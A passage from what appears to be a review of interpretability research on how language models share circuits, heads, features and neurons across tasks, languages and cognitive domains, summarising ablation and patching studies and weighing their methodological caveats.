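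### Heads that pick items from a list

Many tasks require a model to find the items in its prompt that meet some condition. In *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025) identified attention heads that do this in Llama-70B. When a prompt lists several objects and asks for the fruit, these filter heads attend from the end of the prompt to the fruit. Like the mover heads in the name circuit, they attend to a particular item, but their queries represent the condition the item must meet.

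The researchers tested this by taking the filter heads' queries from a prompt that asked for a fruit and inserting them into a prompt that had a different list and asked for a vehicle. In 86% of cases, the model then favoured the fruit in the new list over all the other items. The effect was almost as strong when the first list contained no fruit, so it did not depend on copying a particular answer. Adding the "fruit" and "vehicle" queries together produced a query for items that are either a fruit or a vehicle, though this worked only 65% of the time.

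Sharma and colleagues selected attention heads using object categories, and the same heads also worked for some other conditions. Moving their queries changed the answer in 84% of cases for people's professions, 58% for the country of a landmark and 50% for nationality, but only 4% for rhymes. The heads therefore seem to filter by meaning rather than sound. The queries also worked across languages and list formats.

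To find out whether the model needs these heads, the researchers ablated them on six tasks, using only questions that the full model answered correctly:

| Task | Accuracy without filter heads | Accuracy without random heads |
|---|---|---|
| Select the matching item | 22.5% | 99.6% |
| Select it by multiple choice | 0.4% | 100% |
| Select the first match | 13.1% | 97.3% |
| Select the last match | 9.2% | 99.4% |
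| Count the matches | 89.8% | 99.2% |
| Check whether there is a match | 98.6% | 99.2% |

Each set contained less than 2% of the model's heads. The model evidently depends on filter heads to select an item, but much less to count matches or check whether there are any. Llama-70B may have other ways to do those two tasks.

The model can also select items in another way. When the question comes before the list, the model can mark each item as a match or not as it reads, so moving the queries has almost no effect. Sharma and colleagues added such a mark to an item by replacing its activations with those from a prompt in which it was the right answer. The model then chose that item even though it fitted neither of the questions involved. So slightly reordering a prompt can make a model use a different mechanism for what looks like the same task.

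Filter heads are also distinct from the other types. In the object task, moving the queries of the same number of induction or function-vector heads instead almost never changed the answer as intended. The 70-billion-parameter model is far larger than those in most circuit studies, so these results are some of the best causal evidence that large models have general-purpose heads.

### Shared parts across languages

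A multilingual model might have separate circuits for each language or one circuit that works in several. In *The Same but Different*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) compared English and Chinese, starting with the task of identifying the indirect object. They measured how often each attention head in BLOOM-560M, a multilingual model, made a large contribution. These frequencies correlated at 0.72 between the English and Chinese versions of the task, and at 0.48 between the English version and an English past-tense task. A correlation of 0.48 is high for two such different tasks, perhaps because some heads are important for nearly everything.

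In addition to contribution scores, which don't involve an intervention, Zhang and colleagues used path patching to find the circuits. They found that mostly the same heads in BLOOM do the same jobs in English and Chinese. They also found similar circuits in GPT-2 small, which is trained on English, and in a separate Chinese model with the same architecture. Those two models share no parts, so they must have learned similar procedures independently.

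Past-tense verbs gave a less uniform result. English changes "walk" to "walked", while Chinese leaves the verb unchanged. In Qwen2-0.5B, heads that copy the verb matter in both languages, but the last few MLP blocks matter only in English. Ablating those blocks reduced how often the right verb was the model's top prediction from 58% to 18% in English, but hardly changed the Chinese figure from its initial 25%. Although the model usually fails the Chinese task even without ablation, the experiment suggests that a model can combine a shared circuit with parts for one language's grammar.

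Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, looked for the attention heads that determine which language a model writes in, using Gaperon models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. For each of four European languages, they patched heads' average activations on prompts in that language into English prompts, one head at a time. They then selected the ten heads that most increased the probability of continuing in that language. In the 8-billion-parameter model, any two languages share five to eight of their ten heads (a Jaccard index of 0.33 to 0.67). Across all three sizes the index is at least 0.18, compared with less than 0.01 by chance. So even the choice between languages depends partly on shared heads, which presumably carry different information for each language.

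Features give a more detailed picture of what languages share. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic. They trained a replacement model that approximates the original's MLP blocks with 30 million features. For each prompt, they drew an attribution graph, which shows how these features influence one another and the output. The graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original. They tested this hypothesis by changing features in Claude itself.

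Researchers asked a language model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features they had classed as multilingual, 20 were active for all three prompts, although only ten were influential enough to appear in all three simplified graphs of the model's computation. Interventions gave better evidence that the model reuses features across languages. When the researchers replaced the features for "antonym" with features for "synonym" taken from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym in the language of each of the three prompts. When they replaced the features for "small" with those for "hot", it gave the opposite of "hot", again in the language of the prompt. They could also change the language of the answer without changing its meaning.

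These experiments show that some of the same features have the same effect in three languages, but the interventions had to be unnaturally strong. To make the model produce synonyms, the researchers had to set the new features to six times their normal activation. They also compared which features were active on a larger set of translated paragraphs, and found that languages shared more features in the middle layers than near the input or output, and more in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model. This comparison is only correlational, because a feature can be active in two languages without affecting the output in both.

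### Addition outside arithmetic

Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 along two parallel paths. One path estimates the sum as near 92. The other computes the last digit, using a feature that responds when a number ending in 6 is added to a number ending in 9. Together they give 95.

The feature for the last digit is also active in texts that contain no explicit sum. In a table of astronomical observations, it is active where a period that started at minute 6 and lasted about 39 minutes should end at minute 45. It is also active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal was founded, gives the publication year, 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with one for adding two numbers that end in 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, which matches the last digit of 9 + 9.

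The citation is therefore a causal example of reuse between tasks that look unrelated. For the astronomical table, Lindsey and colleagues report only that the feature is active. They also describe addition as an intermediate step. In "(4 + 5) * 3", the features for 4 + 5 promote the answer "9", but they also contribute to a later computation that gives 27. These examples show that such reuse exists in a commercial model, but not that it is common. Lindsey and colleagues chose to present successful cases, and their method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

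De Varda and colleagues study arithmetic more systematically, comparing 13 models. Circuit overlap correlates with accuracy less strongly in Spanish (0.58) than in English, and the Italian correlation of 0.47 is not statistically significant with so few models. On individual problems in Llama-3.1-8B, use of the digit circuit accounts for 11% of the variation in whether English answers are right, about as much as the model's uncertainty over its next token. In Spanish, circuit use accounts for 5% and uncertainty for 20%. In all three languages, circuit use predicted correct answers at least as well as probes trained to do so.

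When de Varda and colleagues balanced the samples so that 80% of answers in each format were right, the circuit from any format, not just digits, predicted accuracy in every other format, with correlations between 0.26 and 0.53. But a digit circuit based only on wrong answers had little or no predictive value. These results are consistent with a common arithmetic circuit that models use to varying degrees, although the researchers have no theory of why overlap and accuracy are correlated. Their patching check also doesn't show whether using the circuit more would correct a wrong answer.

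In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) tried to correct wrong arithmetic answers. They gave Llama-3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters the same problems as equations, Python code and short stories. For each format, they selected the most important neurons in the later MLP blocks, using only problems the model had solved, and kept those common to all three. When a model failed on an equation but solved the same problem as code or a story, they copied the activations of the shared neurons from the successful run into the failed one. In the largest model, copying about 50 neurons per layer corrected more than 97% of errors in addition and subtraction and 80% to 85% in multiplication. Copying the activations of random neurons corrected almost none.

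Naganna and colleagues conclude that the failures come from the state of a shared circuit, not from the model using a different one. However, their intervention covers layers where a probe can already read the answer, so the copied activations may contain the finished result. If so, the model did not need to redo the calculation. The experiment does show that the shared neurons carry the answer in a form the model can use in either format.

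Ablation gives better evidence that these neurons matter in all three formats. Removing them sharply reduced the score for the right answer, while removing the same number of random neurons had little effect. Keeping only the shared neurons in the later MLP blocks preserved most of the performance, as long as the attention heads and earlier layers were left intact. The researchers also classified the neurons by the patterns they respond to, such as a range of sums or a particular remainder. These classifications overlapped considerably, with an average Jaccard index of 0.75 for each pair of formats, but only 31% of the shared neurons had exactly the same classification in all three.

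## Do unrelated tasks share parts as well?

Most of the comparisons so far involve tasks that plausibly need similar steps, such as finding the right name and finding the right colour. If unrelated tasks overlap just as much, the overlap between similar tasks is weak evidence of a common mechanism. Li and Subramani compared six more varied tasks: adding two-digit numbers, evaluating expressions such as "true and (false or true)", identifying the indirect object, answering multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects in a passage, and answering science exam questions from the easy and challenge sets of the ARC benchmark, which count as two tasks. They studied two Gemma 2 models from Google, two Llama 3.2 models from Meta and Qwen3-4B from Alibaba.

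They tested whether each circuit was consistent and specific. A circuit is consistent if mostly the same parts matter in every example of the task, so that it describes the task as a whole. It is specific if ablating it harms that task more than ablating other tasks' circuits does. Without this difference, the circuit reveals little about how the model does that task in particular.

### Building a circuit from single examples

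A typical circuit study averages each part's importance over all the examples of a task and returns one circuit. This assumes that the model processes every example the same way, and *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) points out that no step of the procedure tests that assumption.

Li and Subramani began with a separate circuit for each of 1,000 examples. For each example, they scored every part of the model and kept the top 10%. Llama-3.2-3B has 700 components, so each example's circuit contains 70 of them. The task circuit consists of the parts that appear in at least half of the example circuits. The measure of consistency is

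reuse = average share of an example's circuit that also belongs to the task circuit

If 56 of an example's 70 components belong to the task circuit, reuse for that example is 80%.

The researchers did all this twice, once with components and once with neurons. They preferred neurons to sparse autoencoder features partly because Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, that circuits made of neurons can be just as sparse.

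They also used two scoring methods. Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) is the averaged-gradient form of attribution patching described earlier. Relevance patching (RelP), which Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) introduced in *RelP*, replaces the gradient with a less noisy quantity, computed backwards from the output while treating attention weights and some other nonlinear factors as constants. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, RelP's estimates correlated at 0.956 with the effects of real patching, compared with 0.006 for plain attribution patching. But EAP-IG also corrects the plain gradient, so this comparison does not show whether RelP or EAP-IG is more accurate.

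The harm from ablating a circuit counts only where it exceeds the harm from ablating a matched random control, which Li and Subramani drew from outside the circuit:

necessity = (accuracy without the control set − accuracy without the circuit) / accuracy of the intact model

If a model answers 100% of questions correctly when intact, 70% without the control set and 20% without the circuit, the circuit's necessity is 0.5.

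### Consistent components, specific neurons

Components and neurons gave nearly opposite results:

| Units and method | Median reuse | Mean necessity | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Components, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.56 | 0.7 points |
| Components, RelP | 78.4% | 0.11 | 5.4 points |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 3.9% | 0.49 | 29.4 points |
| Neurons, RelP | 4.5% | 0.50 | 26.8 points |

The same components matter in most examples of a task, but they matter for the other tasks too. With EAP-IG, ablating a task's own circuit lowers accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit. The gap is larger with RelP, but almost entirely because of the two Gemma models, where it is about 13 points. In the other three models it is between −1.0 and 1.1 points.

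Ablating a task's neuron circuit harms that task far more than the others, but the circuit contains only about 4% of the neurons that matter in a given example. In Gemma-2-2B, the circuit for the ARC challenge questions has only about 170 of the model's 239,616 neurons, yet ablating them removes more than half of the model's accuracy on those questions.

The contrast between components and neurons held when Li and Subramani replaced activations with averages instead of zeros. The gaps were then 1.6 and 6.9 points for components and 36.1 and 30.7 for neurons. It is less certain that the component circuits are necessary, because every EAP-IG circuit contains more than half of the model's MLP blocks, which leaves too few outside it for a control with the same composition. This problem doesn't affect the specificity gap, which compares circuits with one another.

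High consistency can also be misleading, because parts that recur in every example may have more to do with processing the prompt than with solving the task. Li and Subramani tracked component circuits over the training of OLMo-2-1B, a small open model, and found that the circuits were most consistent within the first 32 billion of about 4 trillion tokens. At that point the model was still near chance on addition, the colour questions and the science questions.

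In indirect object identification, for example, ablating the neuron circuit for the task leaves accuracy unchanged, and so does ablating the 256 sparse-autoencoder features that recur across examples in Gemma-2-2B. But ablating the most important 10% of features for each example separately reduces the probability of the right name by a factor of at least 160,000. The researchers conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ from one example to the next.

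Features are a possible compromise if neurons are too small and components too large, but in Gemma-2-2B, feature circuits behave much like neuron circuits. Their average reuse is 17.3%, compared with 9.4% for neurons in this model and at least 91% for components. Much of the increase over neurons comes from addition, where reuse rises from 4% to 41%. The specificity gap is 28.3% of the intact model's accuracy for features, 29.7% for neurons and about zero for components. A sparse autoencoder with four times as many features did not improve consistency on the three tasks tested.

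*Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (2025) also reports fairly specific groups of features. Ablating the groups for facts about countries left accuracy on most other prompts at or near 100%, although ablating those for verb forms lowered accuracy to as low as 62%.

### The MLP blocks common to every task

In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belong to all six EAP-IG circuits, and 14 of them are MLP blocks. Some overlap is inevitable because the model has only 28 such blocks and each circuit contains at least 16. But random selection would put only about three blocks in all six circuits, so the tasks evidently tend to use many of the same ones.

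The other three components are attention heads. One, in layer 4, directs 76% of its attention to the marker at the start of the text. Researchers call this an attention sink, since the marker carries little information about the prompt. Another, in layer 15, directs 74% of its attention to the body of the prompt, mainly to digits in addition and to names in indirect object identification. The third divides its attention between the marker and the prompt. These observations come from 16 prompts per task. Li and Subramani did not examine what the 14 MLP blocks do.

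They suggest that MLP blocks may serve as shared infrastructure, for example by storing knowledge or turning tokens into a more useful representation. Two results from GPT-2 small fit this idea. Hanna and colleagues found that a circuit for subject-verb agreement performed badly despite overlapping heavily with a good one, probably because it lacked the connection from the input to the first MLP block. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports a circuit for indirect object identification with only three connections: from the input to the first MLP block, from there to a head in layer 10, and from that head to the output. This circuit gets 86.7% of prompts right.

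Most pairs of circuits also have components they do not share. Li and Subramani ablated these separately, using stricter circuits in which every component had to matter in all 1,000 examples. For five of the six tasks, ablating the components found only in that task's circuit harmed the other tasks about as much as the task itself, or more. These components may be noise from the scoring method, or relevant but insufficient on their own.

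Addition is the exception, since ablating its exclusive components removed 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% of the accuracy on the other tasks. In the Llama models, nearly every MLP block is in the circuit for every addition problem, so any block missing from another task's circuit counts as exclusive to addition when the two tasks are compared. Some of these blocks apparently matter much more for arithmetic than for the other tasks.

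### Why the circuits overlap

Two tasks may share an MLP block but rely on different neurons inside it, or on different features held in superposition. The low overlap between neuron circuits supports this explanation, but it doesn't show that neurons are the right unit of analysis. The results for features suggest that smaller units alone will not produce circuits that are both consistent and specific. *Interpreting LM Parameters*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, proposes dividing the model's weights into simpler subcomponents, since heads, neurons and layers do not always match individual computations.

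The way researchers test a circuit also contributes to the overlap. On any input, a model probably uses many circuits at once, and some of them, such as those that capitalise the first word of a sentence, are likely to be common, as *How to Think About Activation Patching* suggests. Attribution scores mostly exclude what these circuits do when it is the same for the clean and the corrupted input, but ablation removes it too. Researchers might include an MLP block in the addition circuit because it helps with addition, but ablating it would also disrupt everything else it does. Low specificity is then evidence that the block has many uses, but not that all the tasks use it in the same way.

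Some of the overlap is an artefact of counting an entire MLP block as one part. In Gemma-2-2B, an example's circuit is limited to 24 components, and EAP-IG selects 20 to 24 of them from the model's 26 MLP blocks. When all 24 are MLP blocks, any two circuits must share at least 22, which gives a Jaccard index of at least 0.85. It is therefore unsurprising that some pairs of tasks have identical circuits in the Gemma models.

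This cannot explain all the overlap. In Llama-3.2-3B, the average index for two tasks is about 0.35, compared with about 0.16 for random circuits with the same numbers of heads and MLP blocks. The specificity gap is also close to zero in the Llama and Qwen models, so that result does not depend on the forced overlap in Gemma.

However, correcting for the size of the parts can change which ones appear universal. *Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve tasks in GPT-2 small and divided each part's score by its number of parameters. It classified nine parts as universal, all of them attention heads in the first three layers. Intervening on the directions these heads use favoured the right answer in all twelve tasks, while the same kind of intervention on six later heads specific to indirect object identification helped only that task. The study used a different model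 and method from Li and Subramani's, so the correction for size may not be the only reason the results differ. Both studies still found parts that matter for every task they tested.

Li and Subramani also consider that this sharing may be useful. A model that can apply the same operation to new material may generalise better than one with a separate circuit for each task. The filter heads described earlier fit this idea, because their queries work across many kinds of list. The MLP blocks might also perform the same operation in each task, but there is no comparable evidence that they do.

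### Two methods, two circuits

With both EAP-IG and RelP, components are consistent across tasks and neurons are task-specific, but the two methods often select different components. For the same task and model, their component circuits have an average Jaccard index of only 0.23, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks average 0.56. The choice of method therefore affects which components are selected more than the choice of task does.

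The two methods tend to select different kinds of parts. In the Gemma models, EAP-IG circuits consist almost entirely of MLP blocks, whereas RelP circuits contain many more attention heads. EAP-IG also selects more parts from early layers. When the parts are neurons, changing the task alters the circuit more than changing the method does. The circuits that the two methods find for the same task have an index of 0.16, which is low but higher than the index for nearly all pairs of different tasks.

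Methods for scoring importance may disagree most about the less important parts. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) studies one narrow grammar task in Pythia-1B and reports that RelP and integrated gradients agree on 44 of the 50 most important neurons. Both methods rank all 18 neurons in the final circuit in their top 35. However, two variants of the scoring procedure agree on 42 of the top 50 neurons but only 356 of the top 1,024. Li and Subramani's example circuits contain about 23,000 to 35,000 neurons each, so they extend far into the range where agreement is likely to be poor.

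Even a single method can give unstable results. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) repeatedly resampled the examples for three tasks and searched for circuits made of connections. Circuits for the same task had an average Jaccard index of 0.56. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, changing two settings of EAP-IG for the greater-than task reduced the index to 0.086, although both circuits disagreed with the full model on about 20% of prompts. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) also reports that different phrasings of the same input activate distinct circuits.

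A model may also have several circuits that perform the same task well. Chen and colleagues searched GPT-2 small for a second circuit for indirect object identification, with a penalty for reusing connections from the first. Both circuits get every prompt right when run alone. They have 1,158 and 1,289 connections but share only 96, compared with about 46 expected by chance. Chen and colleagues argue that superposition makes such alternatives likely, because many combinations of small contributions can add up to nearly the same output.

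Each circuit can do the task in isolation, but neither seems to act as a backup for the other in the full model. Removing either one lowers accuracy to about 46%, even though nearly all of the other is still present. The circuits' success in isolation therefore doesn't mean that the model has two independent mechanisms.

Low overlap is weak evidence that two mechanisms differ. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this with a copying task in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models, using prompts with either common or rare tokens. The circuits contained different connections, but connections found only with common tokens also helped with rare ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most of the circuits were enough to recover at least 99% of the circuits' performance. As a check, the researchers trained small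 models to follow two different rules, and the same tests detected the difference. The study compares connections, so it doesn't show whether the differences between neuron circuits across examples are equally superficial.

### Overlap and shared algorithms

Li and Subramani found that their addition and science circuits overlap substantially, although the tasks have no obvious procedure in common. This weakens any argument that infers a shared algorithm directly from shared components. Even within one task, overlap doesn't reliably predict what a circuit can do. Hanna and colleagues describe an automatically found circuit for indirect object identification that contains at least 90% of the components in the manually found circuit but has a faithfulness of 0%.

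The objection is weaker against the study by Merullo and colleagues. Their 78% overlap between the names and colours tasks counts only attention heads, so the MLP blocks common to every task did not inflate it. Some of the shared heads, such as the induction heads, may still be general-purpose, but Merullo and colleagues' stronger evidence, the repair experiment, does not depend on the amount of overlap. The study by Lan and colleagues also had a control of the kind Li and Subramani recommend, the circuit for names, which failed on all three of the study's series tasks.

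Overlap between neurons is more informative because unrelated tasks share so few. In Li and Subramani's EAP-IG and RelP circuits, the two sets of ARC questions have an index of 0.35 to 0.56, while no other pair exceeds 0.19. The index of 0.145 that de Varda and colleagues found between arithmetic in digits and in English words looks more substantial by comparison with unrelated tasks, because with the same cut-off of 1% for each example, the EAP-IG circuit for addition in Llama-3.2-3B has about 300 neurons and shares only about three with the average circuit for another task.

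## Do tasks fall into groups that use their own neurons?

Li and Subramani compared only six tasks, which is too few to show whether models have larger groups of neurons, such as one for grammar and another for reasoning. A standard transformer runs every task through the same layers, so it has no such division built in, but one could emerge during training. Two studies have looked for one by comparing circuits across a wider range of tasks.

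### Grammar and reasoning

Hanna and colleagues started from a distinction that Mahowald and colleagues proposed in 2024 between formal and functional language skills. Formal skills are used to produce well-formed language, for example by making a verb agree with its subject. Functional skills are used to do something with language, such as solving a problem or recalling a fact. In people, the two seem to rely on different brain networks.

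Their 2025 study covers five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters and ten tasks. The formal tasks are subject-verb agreement, choosing "he" or "she", choosing "never" or "ever", naming a category, and forming the plural of an invented word ("one trult", "two trults"). The functional tasks are the names, colours, greater-than and capitals tasks described earlier, plus keeping track of which object is in which box.

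For each task, the researchers found the smallest circuit of connections with a faithfulness of at least 0.85. The median Jaccard index between circuits was 0.15 for two formal tasks, 0.11 for two functional tasks and 0.11 for one of each. If models had a separate region for grammar, the formal circuits would overlap heavily with one another and very little with the functional ones. Clustering the tasks by overlap also mixed the two kinds. For instance, subject-verb agreement ended up closer to the greater-than task than to naming a category.

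Most of the connections shared by all the circuits run between MLP blocks, and every MLP block appears in every circuit. Leaving out these shared connections cut the circuits to half their size or less, but lowered the median index only from 0.11 to 0.10. Two tasks without language, symbolic arithmetic and repeating a random token, still had an average index of 0.09 with the formal tasks, so the overlap doesn't seem to come just from the tasks' shared use of language.

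Cross-task faithfulness gave better evidence for two groups. The median was 0.11 when a formal circuit performed another formal task and 0.14 when a functional circuit performed another functional task. Across the groups, it was 0.01 in one direction and 0.05 in the other. These are all low scores, so a typical circuit can do little of another task even within its own group. But when the researchers clustered tasks by which circuits perform them best, all five formal tasks ended up together. The formal tasks also clustered together when the circuits consisted of whole components, or of single dimensions of the components' outputs. (Hanna and colleagues call these dimensions neurons, but they are not the units inside an MLP block.)

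### Four domains in larger models

Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, tested a finer division with many more tasks. They sorted 46 tasks into four domains according to the brain network that probably supports each one in people:

- Language, which includes choosing "boy" or "boys" after "this" or "those".
- Formal reasoning, which includes arithmetic, logic and predicting the output of computer code.
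- Physical reasoning, such as whether a rubber duck floats.
- Social reasoning, such as how someone feels after winning a competition.

The researchers used six open models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. Each task consists of minimal pairs, which are pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers, such as "86 + 15" and "86 + 16". For each model, they kept only pairs where it answered both problems correctly, and only tasks where these made up at least 60% of the pairs. They used attribution patching to score every MLP neuron at the position just before the answer, and selected the 0.1% that most supported the right answer, or 1,311 to 2,523 neurons depending on the model.

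Two tasks in the same domain share about 23% of their selected neurons (an average Jaccard index of 12.9%), while two tasks in different domains share about 6% (an average index of 3.0%). So even tasks in the same domain use mostly different neurons. Tasks in different domains still overlap far more than chance, since two random sets of this size would have a Jaccard index of only 0.05%.

To test whether the shared neurons matter, Han and colleagues ablated the neurons selected for one task while the model did another, replacing each neuron's activation with its value on the other problem in the pair. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the tasks were in the same domain and 2.5 points when they were in different domains.

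| Domain | Tasks | Overlap within domain | Overlap with other domains | Accuracy drop within domain | Accuracy drop in other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 8 | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

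The overall average of 25.9 points mostly reflects formal reasoning, which accounts for 380 of the 580 pairs of tasks within a domain. If each domain had equal weight, the average would be about 19 points. Some of the formal tasks are also nearly the same, such as addition in digits and addition in words. The evidence is weakest for social reasoning, where the difference between the drops within and across domains was not statistically significant.

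The researchers also clustered the tasks by overlap, without using the domain labels. The groups matched the four domains well, with an adjusted Rand index of 0.78, where 1 is a perfect match and about 0 is no better than chance. However, they set the number of groups to four in advance, so the clustering doesn't show that the tasks naturally fall into four groups.

### Could the choice of prompts explain the groups?

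Tasks in the same domain often have similar prompts. Physical problems involve objects and materials, social problems involve people and feelings, and seven of the nine physical tasks use the same template. The neurons might therefore reflect a prompt's topic or format rather than the reasoning it requires.

Han and colleagues tested this first by applying the same method to GPT-2 small. The model got both problems right in 77% of the language pairs but in only 3% to 9% of pairs in the other domains. Those lower scores fall below the 25% expected from guessing because GPT-2 tends to rank the same answer higher in both problems. Its overlap was 2.7 times as high within domains as across them, compared with 3.5 to 5.9 times in the six larger models. Without the language tasks, GPT-2's ratio fell to 1.6. So GPT-2 separates language from the three kinds of reasoning, but hardly separates those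 three from each other.

This is good evidence that the prompts and the method alone do not produce the groups. It is weaker evidence for the researchers' conclusion that the groups depend on a model's ability to solve the tasks, because GPT-2 is also much smaller and older than the other models. In addition, attribution patching has little to measure if a model hardly distinguishes the two problems in a pair.

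The second test compared the prompts directly. Clustering tasks by the words they contain gave an adjusted Rand index of 0.12. Average word vectors gave 0.36, and sentence embeddings, which represent the meaning of a whole sentence as a vector, gave 0.39, all well below the 0.78 for neurons. Belonging to the same domain also predicted neuron overlap after the researchers controlled for each kind of similarity, but the effect was much smaller with sentence embeddings (a coefficient of 0.14) than with the other measures (0.38 to 0.47). Similar prompts may therefore account for a good part of the grouping, though apparently not all of it. Varying the template would be a stronger test for the physical tasks.

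The choice of tasks also affects how unified a domain looks. Five of the eight language tasks in this study involve agreement, such as matching a noun to "this" or "these", compared with two of Hanna and colleagues' five formal tasks. Agreement may be a special case. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) compared 67 grammatical phenomena in seven models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters. For each phenomenon, they selected the 1% of dimensions in the layers' outputs whose activity differed most between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences.

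Ablating these dimensions lowered accuracy on the corresponding phenomenon by 7.6 points on average, compared with 1.7 points for random dimensions, although the drop ranged from 0.8 points in a DeepSeek model to 20.9 in a Gemma model. Different kinds of agreement shared 15% to 23% of their dimensions with one another, but only 6% to 8% with other phenomena. Phenomena within some other linguistic categories, such as quantifiers, shared few dimensions even with each other. A set of language tasks dominated by agreement will therefore look more unified than a more varied set, which probably explains part of the difference between the two larger studies.

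The boundaries between kinds of reasoning may depend just as much on which tasks are chosen. For example, *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) reports evidence that models use shared mechanisms to reason about other people's beliefs and to work out what a speaker means in context.

### Selecting units by their activity

Another way to look for specialised parts of a model is to compare how active they are on two kinds of input, as neuroscientists do with brain regions. In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) gave models 240 sentences and 240 strings of invented words. They selected the dimensions of the layers' outputs (131,072 in total in Llama-3.1-8B) that were most active on the sentences relative to the invented words.

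Ablating the top 1% of dimensions severely damaged language in all ten models tested. After this ablation, Mistral-7B continued "The quick brown fox" mostly by repeating the word "fool", but it still gave the usual continuation when random dimensions were ablated instead. Even ablating the top 0.125% clearly lowered scores on three language benchmarks. The selected dimensions were also more active on ordinary sentences than on equations or computer code.

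This shows that the selected dimensions matter, but not that they are specific to language. Hanna and colleagues point out that a few output dimensions have values up to 20 times larger than others in the same layer. These dimensions can easily show a large difference between two sets of inputs, and setting them to zero can ruin a model's performance for reasons unrelated to language. AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that a model without its language units can no longer do any task presented in words. Their ablations therefore don't separate effects on language from effects on reasoning.

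The same method gave mixed results for reasoning. To find units for demanding problems, the researchers compared hard and easy arithmetic. To find units for social reasoning, they compared stories about false beliefs with stories about outdated photographs. Ablation gave evidence of specialised units for demanding problems in only three of ten models, and for social reasoning in four.

AlKhamissi and colleagues suggested that specialisation might be clearer in models larger than theirs, which had at most 13 billion parameters. A follow-up by Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, tested 16 models with 3 to 90 billion parameters, five of which also process images. Its results make this less likely, at least with this method. Ablating the most active units did not lower accuracy significantly more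 than ablating random ones. On one mathematics benchmark, ablating the least active units reduced accuracy most. Ablating units selected for arithmetic harmed social reasoning more than ablating those selected for social reasoning.

How active a part of a model is doesn't determine how much it affects the answer. *Decodable But Not Detachable* (2026) describes earlier work in which intervening on neurons selected for their activity in a particular language had almost no specific effect. Attribution patching partly avoids this problem because it also estimates how strongly the answer depends on each neuron. This may be why Han and colleagues found clearer groups, but their study also used different tasks and a different kind of unit, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the method.

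Features can also form groups. Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models*, sorted sparse-autoencoder features, mainly from Gemma-2-2B, into 270 groups by which tasks activate them. They linked these groups to capabilities such as language understanding. Suppressing the groups linked to a capability lowered the probability of the right answer more than suppressing unrelated groups did.

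This evidence is causal but partly circular, because the researchers had already used the effects of interventions to match groups to capabilities. Their clustering would also have produced groups in any model. The study somewhat supports the idea that related features work together, but it is a weaker test of separate domains than the one by Han and colleagues.

### Same blocks, different neurons

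The findings about groups of neurons and the heavy overlap between whole components can both be true if tasks use different neurons inside the same MLP blocks.

Li and Subramani tested the effect of unit size most directly. They used the same tasks, models and pairs of inputs for components and neurons, and found a far larger specificity gap for neurons. Han and colleagues also found that the neurons for all four domains are concentrated in the same middle and late layers, although language neurons are also common in early layers. A list of the important MLP blocks would therefore look similar for every domain, even though the neurons inside them differ.

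However, Li and Subramani's comparison varies the amount of the model removed as well as the size of the unit. Ablating a component circuit removes far more than ablating a neuron circuit, so it is more likely to damage other tasks.

Small units are also not enough to reveal groups if a study keeps too many of them. Hanna and colleagues found no clear groups in the overlap between circuits of single output dimensions. But those circuits contain a share of the model similar to that of their component circuits, which include around 25% of components. Han and colleagues tested the effect of the cut-off by repeating their comparison with different numbers of neurons:

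| Neurons kept | Overlap within domains | Overlap across domains | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 5.4 |
| 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 4.3 |
| 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 2.1 |
| 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 1.4 |

Chance explains only a small part of the 10.2% overlap across domains. Larger sets do overlap more by chance, but random sets containing 5% of the neurons would have an index of only about 2.6%. The rest is probably because many moderately important neurons are useful for all kinds of tasks. Ablation gave a similar result in Qwen2.5-32B. Ablating 0.1% of neurons lowered accuracy by 18 points within domains and 2 points across them, while ablating 5% lowered it by 43 and 17 points. Domains are therefore separated mainly in the neurons that matter most.

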